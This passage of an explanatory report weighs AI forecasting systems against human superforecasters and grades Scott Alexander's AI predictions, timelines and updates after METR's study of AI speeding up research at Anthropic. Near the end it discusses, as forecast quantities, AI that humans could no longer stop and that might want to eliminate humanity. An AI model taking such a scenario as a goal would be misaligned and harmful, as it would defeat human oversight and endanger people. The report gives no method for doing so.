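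Metaculus runs a simple version for comparison. Wilson describes a prompt of about 30 lines that includes a news summary and instructions to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. It also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The program runs the prompt five times and combines the results. Cassi AI's more elaborate system breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each, and has several models make forecasts. Another model then uses their reasoning to produce a final number.

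Alexander tried a commercial system from FutureSearch, the company run by Dan Schwarz. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections, so he asked how likely it was that the US rate of colds would halve by 2040. In five minutes and for $8, the system produced a forecast of 7%, citing 212 sources. The reasons given were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, fifty years of vaccine research had failed, the project had little money for its goal, and people might not bother with regular nasal sprays for a mild illness.

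A second system, from a company called Preseen, gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on an ambiguity in the wording. The agreement is encouraging, but forecasters who read the same material can make the same mistakes, and nobody can score the answers until 2040. FutureSearch's answer also mentioned that the US doesn't routinely count colds, so its 7% partly reflects the difficulty of proving that colds had halved. The general-AI question has a larger version of this problem.

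Preseen's founder told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and FutureSearch claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes both claims, though he acknowledges that the second could be luck. He gives no trading records for either, and FutureSearch had given him access to its system for the article. He is also less likely to hear about bots that lost money, because their owners are less likely to start companies and publicize their results.

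Even if the claims are true, they are weak evidence that AI has better judgment than people. Alexander's explanation is that a bot can search hundreds of small markets a week for mistakes that a human would need hours to find. Preseen's founder did not expect to repeat the result, because the AI had already made most of the easy profits on Kalshi.

### The ForecastBench result

Two weeks after Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gave it some support. ForecastBench is the institute's running test of AI forecasts. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and the rest from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger had reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters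 were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model. By July 2026 the best system, Cassi's, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

"Indistinguishable" means that the test did not find a difference. The difference may be small, or the test may be too weak to detect it. The institute acknowledged that its human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the statistical adjustment it uses to compare them with newer AI forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

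Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, considers this a fatal flaw. Its chief executive, Hatch, points out in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that today's models and the superforecasters have not answered any of the same questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they normally rely on discussion and updating. Good Judgment has an obvious commercial interest, but both points are correct. Hatch proposes a contest with the same questions, start time, information and scoring for both sides, and reports that no AI lab has accepted.

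Good Judgment also suspects that the AIs are copying the market price. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price on its market questions, and an earlier model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026) found that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench clearly beat the price, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. This weakens the case for both sides, because when copying the price works about as well as anything else, a tie between people and AI is weak evidence about the judgment of either.

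Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* comparison of forecasts about US interest rates as evidence of the value of human judgment. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters kept its probability at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and an AI briefly fell below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but a forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score only 0.0064 worse than theirs, so it would take many such cases to show a real advantage.

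### People and bots on the same questions

Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament comes closer to the contest Hatch wants. Ten professional forecasters and the bots answered the same 99 questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions and combined their forecasts into one team forecast. It also combined the professionals' forecasts into one.

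The head-to-head score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the professionals gave to what happened. A negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of this table converts each average score into the probability the bots would have given to an outcome if the professionals had given it 70%. The scores are from Wilson.

| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 70% |
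|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The gap between professionals and bots nearly disappeared in a year, and it was not statistically significant in either 2026 season. The spring result is compatible with anything from a 4.9-point lead for the professionals to a 2.4-point lead for the bots.

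Individually, people did better in spring, when nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot. The two results are consistent because the professionals could see and discuss each other's forecasts, so their individual scores already included some of the benefit of teamwork, while the bots had more to gain from being combined. The ranking also used total points, which penalised bots that missed questions. One of Preseen's bots answered only 71 of the 99 questions but had a higher average than six of the professionals. By summer, only four professionals beat every bot.

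These questions all resolve within months, and Hatch says Metaculus's professionals are not the same as Good Judgment's superforecasters. Still, this is the best evidence available, and it suggests the two teams are tied on short-term questions with clear answers.

The Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with about fifty questions, is a looser test. It rewards forecasting early as well as accurately, which suits bots. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a Preseen bot came third. Metaculus users then gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes was first and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen but calls such results "more like exhibition results" than strict comparisons. The Cup is also noisy. When Alexander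 checked the summer standings, only two humans and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and one of Preseen's bots had fallen to 40th.

In July Alexander thought the best people and the best bots were too close to separate, with bots perhaps slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere. That matches the tournament results well. In November he wrote that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and the Cup. This claim is a little too strong, because the professionals' team was still narrowly ahead in the summer results published two weeks later.

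For most users, an AI that only matches human forecasters is good enough. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so only a few institutions do it, while anyone can ask an AI about a charity they have just read about. Alexander would also like ordinary chatbots to forecast. He argues that a chatbot could tell people how likely a recession is under each candidate, though it shouldn't tell them how to vote. He doubts this will improve public debate much, because people who already have a chatbot on their phone still repeat claims it would tell them are false.

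### Is there a ceiling?

If bots keep improving at their recent rate, they should be well ahead of the best human forecasters by mid-2027. In a passage that Alexander quotes, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict instead that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They argue that much forecasting error is irreducible, because it comes from chance in the events themselves, and that people are already close to that limit. Alexander usually disagrees with the pair, but he has thought about this prediction longer than any of their others without finding a decisive refutation. He treats it as a test of whether human ability is close to the limit in other areas too, such as persuasion and research.

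Daniel Reeves similarly argues that there may be little left for AI to find if the knowledge of thousands of bettors adds so little to a simple model's forecasts. In the 2010 study he co-wrote, markets barely beat such a model at predicting film takings. Their advantage was even smaller in American football, where their typical error was only 3% below the simple model's.

Astral Codex Ten's reply about film was that the simple model already contained most of the useful information, and this applies to football too. Adding the two teams' win-loss records to a model that knew only which team was at home improved it by 0.8 percentage points. The market improved on that by another 0.4 points. Sports leagues also deliberately make results hard to predict by using salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched.

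Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated that last argument. They looked separately at games between winning and losing teams, which were 37% of all games, and the market's advantage was still small. Its typical error was 13.0 points, compared with 13.5 for the model with win-loss records. Alexander has better evidence from world events. On Metaculus, professionals beat a constant answer of 50% by about 0.13 on the Brier score, while the football markets beat it by about 0.04. The limit in football therefore can't be the limit for geopolitics, but this doesn't show how far above the professionals the geopolitical limit is.

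To estimate that, Alexander uses a scale on which professionals score about 35, the best AI forecasters about 30, and a perfect forecaster 100. He then makes three guesses at where AI might stop:

- If AI improves on the best people by as much as markets improved on simple models, it reaches 56.
- If it improves on the forecasting team Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety improved on earlier superforecasters, it reaches 65.
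- If top forecasters are as far from perfect play as top chess players, whom computers can now beat after giving up more than two pawns, it reaches 85.

When the market gives an event a 50% chance and the event happens, these three AIs would on average have given it 54%, 56% and 62%, which is the gain of 4 to 12 percentage points he expects.

The gain is larger than it looks. A well-calibrated forecaster who averages 54% on events that happen could be saying 64% on half of such questions and 36% on the other half, while the market says 50% on all of them. An average of 62% would correspond to about 75% and 25%. Under Metaculus's head-to-head scoring, these leads would be about 4 and 13 points a question. The spring tournament's margin of error was 3.6 points, so the larger lead could easily show up in one season, but the smaller one might not.

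The estimates are rough. Alexander chose the analogies because they were available, and he admits that AI did an increasing share of the arithmetic. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond top humans. Both sides could still claim victory, because Kapoor and Narayanan never specified how large a lead would be "meaningful". People also use AI in their own forecasts, so the human standard will rise as the bots improve.

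Alexander has already rejected one answer from the AI forecasters. He asked for the probability of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. People in his movement to reduce the risks of AI had recently put most of their money and effort into such a treaty. He decided the question was too different from those on which AI forecasters have proved themselves, and noted that AI experts have sometimes beaten superforecasters at predicting AI's progress. He also admitted it was "a bad look" to complain about people ignoring these systems and then ignore them the first time their forecasts conflicted with his own views.

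The doubt about unusual questions is fair, and in his November article he calls finding out how accuracy declines on them the main task for research. But the experts' record covers only how fast AI will improve, which is a different question from whether two rival governments will sign a treaty. He could also have accepted the forecast and still supported the campaign. If the treaty would prevent a catastrophe, even a 1% chance of getting it signed could be worth a great deal of money, provided the campaign makes a real difference to that chance.

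## How well have Alexander's own AI forecasts held up?

Alexander published five-year predictions about AI in 2018 and 2023, and longer-range forecasts in June 2026. Only the 2018 list has reached its deadline. He has also made separate bets on AI, including a public one on image generation.

### The 2018 list

In Slate Star Codex's *Five More Years* (2018), Alexander made six yes-or-no predictions about AI with a deadline of 15 February 2023.

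| Prediction | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public can order a driverless ride in some US city | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| The same in at least five of the ten largest US cities | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| Self-driving trucks have replaced at least 5% of US truck drivers | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| The average person can buy a self-driving car for under $100,000 | 30% | No | 0.09 |
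| AI beats a top human player at the video game StarCraft | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) still exists | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |

The errors add up to 0.36, and dividing by six gives a Brier score of 0.06.

Waymo had offered driverless rides to the public around Phoenix since 2020, but no company offered them in as many as five of the ten largest cities. Carmakers were well behind their own plans. Ford had expected to bring self-driving technology to market in 2021. Instead, Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture after spending $3.6 billion, according to *predictions scorecard 2023 january 01* (2023), on the roboticist Rodney Brooks's website. MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, still operates.

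The StarCraft result is the least certain of the six. In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional player Grzegorz Komincz 5–0. Komincz was among the strongest players but not the world champion. If "top human player" means the very best, the prediction arguably failed, which would make its squared error 0.49 and raise the overall score to 0.13.

Six predictions are too few to show much. The outcome Alexander thought more likely happened every time, so 0.06 is the best possible score for those probabilities. If his probabilities had been exactly right and the events independent, his expected score would have been about 0.17, and he would have had only a one-in-five chance of getting all six right. But the events weren't independent, since four were about self-driving vehicles and mostly test one belief, that the technology would spread slowly. A fifth, that MIRI would survive,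 has little to do with AI progress.

For comparison, Bayesian Investor answered the same six questions in 2018 and would have scored 0.17. Nearly all of the difference from Alexander's score arises because Bayesian Investor gave 60% to both the truck drivers and the affordable self-driving car. Alexander was right to be more sceptical of both, but again this was largely one judgment.

He also made some predictions without probabilities. He correctly said there would be no "Truckpocalypse" of mass unemployment among drivers. He also expected AI to achieve spectacular things without anyone admitting that these achievements meant anything broader, which was too strong, since plenty of people did. None of his numbered AI predictions mentioned language models, although ChatGPT appeared eleven weeks before the grading date. He had allowed for something like this by giving an 80% chance that he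 would completely miss the most important trend of the five years.

### The 2023 list, so far

Alexander's next list runs to 2028 and has many more AI predictions. Five of them give a fair idea of how it is going.

| Prediction for 2028 | Probability | Reading in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A big economic indicator visibly rises or falls as a direct effect of AI | 15% | Unclear |
| A useful AI product with a scratchpad or stable memory | 50% | Leaning yes |
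| AI can make a short cartoon clip to order | 40% | Settled: yes |
| A scientific advance at least as exciting as AI doing a great job of designing drugs | 30% | Settled: yes, if mathematics counts |
| AI is a bigger political issue than abortion | 20% | Unclear |

The cartoon prediction only required a clip that "kind of resembles what you want". By 2025, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo could make such a clip from a written description.

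The scientific advance came from mathematics. Alexander (2026) mentions in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) credits it in *AI #196* jointly to Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge. These results are surely as exciting as a rise in drug applications, though someone could insist that mathematics isn't "scientific research".

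A scratchpad lets a model write notes or intermediate steps before it answers. Many AI products now have one, and many also remember earlier conversations. But Alexander's forecast required a product that "fulfills the promise" of the idea, wording that Bayesian Investor considered too vague to bet on. In June 2026 Alexander was still calling scratchpads "hackish" and worrying that poor memory could hold AI back, so he might not count the forecast as correct.

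The economic prediction depends on what "direct effect" means. Building data centres adds to GDP, for example, but Alexander may have meant the results of using AI rather than spending on it. Bayesian Investor gave either 12% or 20%, depending on how strictly Alexander reads his own words. The political prediction has no stated test either. AI has become a bigger issue since 2023, but Alexander didn't say how he would compare it with abortion, and 2028 is a presidential election year when either issue could dominate.

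Alexander's probabilities imply that about one and a half of these five predictions should come true by 2028. Two already have, and a third probably has, with more than a year to go. This is only weak evidence that he underestimated the pace of AI progress. Predictions with a 2028 deadline can come true early but can't fail until then, so an early check is biased towards finding the forecaster too cautious.

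Bayesian Investor, the more bullish forecaster, is ahead this time, having given the cartoon a 75% chance to Alexander's 40%. Both gave the scientific advance 30%, which looks too low. Alexander was bolder elsewhere on the list. He gave only a 30% chance that the AI critic Gary Marcus could still find three fairly normal situations in which the best language models usually make ridiculous mistakes, and a 65% chance that AI could write a publishable philosophy paper.

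If Alexander was too cautious, so were most other people. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. As another example, Alexander noted in November 2026 that top forecasters had that summer given AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem during the year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, including Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, each with a $1 million prize.

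### His part in *AI 2027*

Alexander's name is on *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, which forecasts much faster progress than any of these. It describes AI going from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, founded the AI Futures Project to write it. He had become known for a 2021 essay predicting the following five years, which Alexander considered almost entirely right up to that point.

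Alexander worked on the scenario as a part-time volunteer. In a post carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025), he said he had done some of the writing and publicity and could not "take credit for the forecast itself". He also said at the time that he saw only about a 20% chance of events moving as fast as the scenario described. Kokotajlo and colleagues also thought AGI could well take longer. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, but that their medians, the dates by which they thought it 50% likely, were somewhat later.

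So far, AI progress has been fast but mostly slower than in the AI 2027 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in the scenario's first year was about 65% as fast as predicted, though most of the qualitative predictions were on time. At that pace, the scenario's 2027 events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026, with more data, they put the pace at about 75%, which by the same arithmetic would mean roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028.

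Alexander's 20% therefore still looks reasonable, although the deadline is a year away. His squared error on the forecast he helped to publicise will be 0.64 if the scenario's timing is right and 0.04 if it is too fast.

### His timelines in June 2026

Alexander set out his own AGI dates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, partly because someone had misrepresented them. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He assumed no nuclear war or similar catastrophe, and no international pause on AI research.

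He starts from the fact that AI can already answer questions in quantum physics, which take more intelligence than most office work. But it is unreliable. It gets confused, makes things up, fails to understand its situation, and is poor at pursuing a goal by itself. He thinks these weaknesses are shrinking quickly. His main evidence is a graph by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, showing the length of tasks that AI can complete. If the graph's exponential trend continues, AI will reach human level near the early end of his range.

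AGI could come even sooner if AI starts to speed up AI research, which is called recursive self-improvement. Alexander calls this one of the biggest blank spots in his model. Nobody knows what happens when a company has far more research talent than computing power to run experiments with. Progress could speed up sharply, or a lack of computing power could stop it.

Several things could also delay AGI. AI has less training data from the best human work than from ordinary work, so progress might slow near the top of the human range. Makeshift forms of memory might not be good enough for real jobs. A worldwide shortage of computing power, which he expects around 2028, could slow progress more than he thinks. The part of his forecast after 2045 mostly allows for the chance that he is wrong about everything.

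He then estimates how long other changes would take after AGI:

| Time from AGI until… | 25% chance it is under | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | – |
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI with its own labs and factories could advance technology by a century in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
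| Humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

He bases his estimate of ten years for wide use on personal computers, which took about twenty years to reach most jobs, and on signs that AI is spreading faster than PCs did. An AGI could also help companies adopt it, while regulation could slow adoption. The second row is based on games such as chess and Go, where computers went from beating professionals to beating everyone within a few years.

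The four-year and ten-year medians imply that AI will probably surpass the greatest human geniuses before ordinary offices finish adopting AI that only matches their staff. Alexander accepts this strange consequence. In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and does more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s.

These figures are hard to reconcile with his 20% for *AI 2027*, although he says he hasn't changed his mind since then. The scenario requires AGI by 2027, to which he gives a 25% chance, and then superhuman AI by the end of that year. He gives only a 25% chance that the second step takes less than a year. The chance of both would be about 6% if the steps were independent, and it should be higher because self-improving AI would make both more likely. But to reach 20%, he would have to be 80% sure that any AGI built by 2027 would become superhuman by the end of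 that year. Perhaps he meant the 20% more loosely.

### The updates of November 2026

Alexander wrote in June that he mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project's latest timelines. Where its members disagreed, he sided with Eli Lifland, a superforecaster, over Kokotajlo. Two months earlier, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) had given median forecasts of mid-2028 from Kokotajlo and mid-2030 from Lifland for an AI that programs so well that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their dates had moved only slightly earlier.

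Then, on 5 November, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimated that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase.

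Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level reached five months later in the *AI 2027* story. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. All of them now expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Even a company that could hire the best researchers in the world would rather fire all its human researchers than do without such an AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

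By Alexander's definition, that last forecast implies at least a 35–65% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, because an AI that can do all white-collar work can also do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Alexander's own estimate was 25%. Lifland and Kokotajlo both made the new forecast, so Alexander can no longer arrive at a late date by siding with the more cautious of the two.

There are good reasons not to adopt the group's new numbers yet. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The AI Futures Project used several methods to turn the estimate into a date and got results from February 2027 to mid-2028, but many of them rely on data from Anthropic, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

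Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the group moved in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the study strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do AI research by itself, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power could still slow it later. Alexander had favoured Lifland's dates because of the same uncertainty, having struggled to follow Kokotajlo's argument that limited computing power wouldn't slow research down. A doubling of speed without hitting that limit is some evidence that Kokotajlo was right.

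*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's graph of task length, which Alexander relies on. METR gives models tasks that people have also done, and rates each task's difficulty by how long the people took. In the original graph, the length of the tasks the best models could complete doubled every four months. The new version adds much longer tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That supports the earlier dates in Alexander's range, though nobody knows what length of task would amount to AGI.

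But models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. According to Newsroom America, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Many knowledge-work jobs depend on this kind of judgment, so there is still some reason to believe the slower half of Alexander's range.

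Alexander doesn't appear to have published new dates since June. In his November article, he discusses forecasters' general habit of underestimating AI but doesn't apply it to his own numbers. By the rule he gave in June, his 25% for 2027 should now be higher, and he hasn't given a reason to abandon the rule.

### The 20% risk of catastrophe

Alexander's best-known AI forecast is his 20% "p(doom)", or probability of doom. In June he defined it as the chance that the first AIs humans could no longer stop will want to eliminate the human population, given how much effort companies now put into safety. If companies did only what ordinary commercial incentives encouraged, he would put it at 50%. He hopes AI will be able to work out how to give AI good values before it becomes powerful enough to take over.

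Alexander's 20% figure covers only the chance that AI wants to eliminate humanity. If it doesn't, he sees a 30% chance that the future goes permanently wrong in another way, such as a dictatorship with abhorrent values or a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence. Together, these imply a 44% chance of a permanently bad future (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3).

Alexander acknowledges that his 20% estimate of the risk is rough. He gives a 40% chance that the US and China will agree to a well-designed pause in time, but he doesn't cut the risk to 12% (0.6 × 20%), partly because a pause would mostly postpone the danger and partly because pauses are more likely in futures that were already safer. He admits he may also favor 20% because it sounds neither too high nor too low. His 40% is far above the 1% and 2.2% that AI forecasters later gave for a treaty enforced by cryptographic checks, though that was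 a narrower question.

Nobody can score Alexander's 20% forecast yet, because in the scenario he considers most likely, the point of no return comes in the late 2030s or early 2040s. Even then, one outcome will be weak evidence. Humanity has a 95% chance of surviving if the true risk is 5%, and an 80% chance if it is 20%, so survival would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.2. If catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to score the forecast. The forecast is also about what AIs want, which could remain unclear if people keep control of them.

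Some of his related forecasts could be easier to check. For example, he gives a 50% chance that a "warning shot" will come before the point of no return. By "warning shot" he means an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as the September 11 attacks or COVID in March 2020 did, which would be hard to miss.
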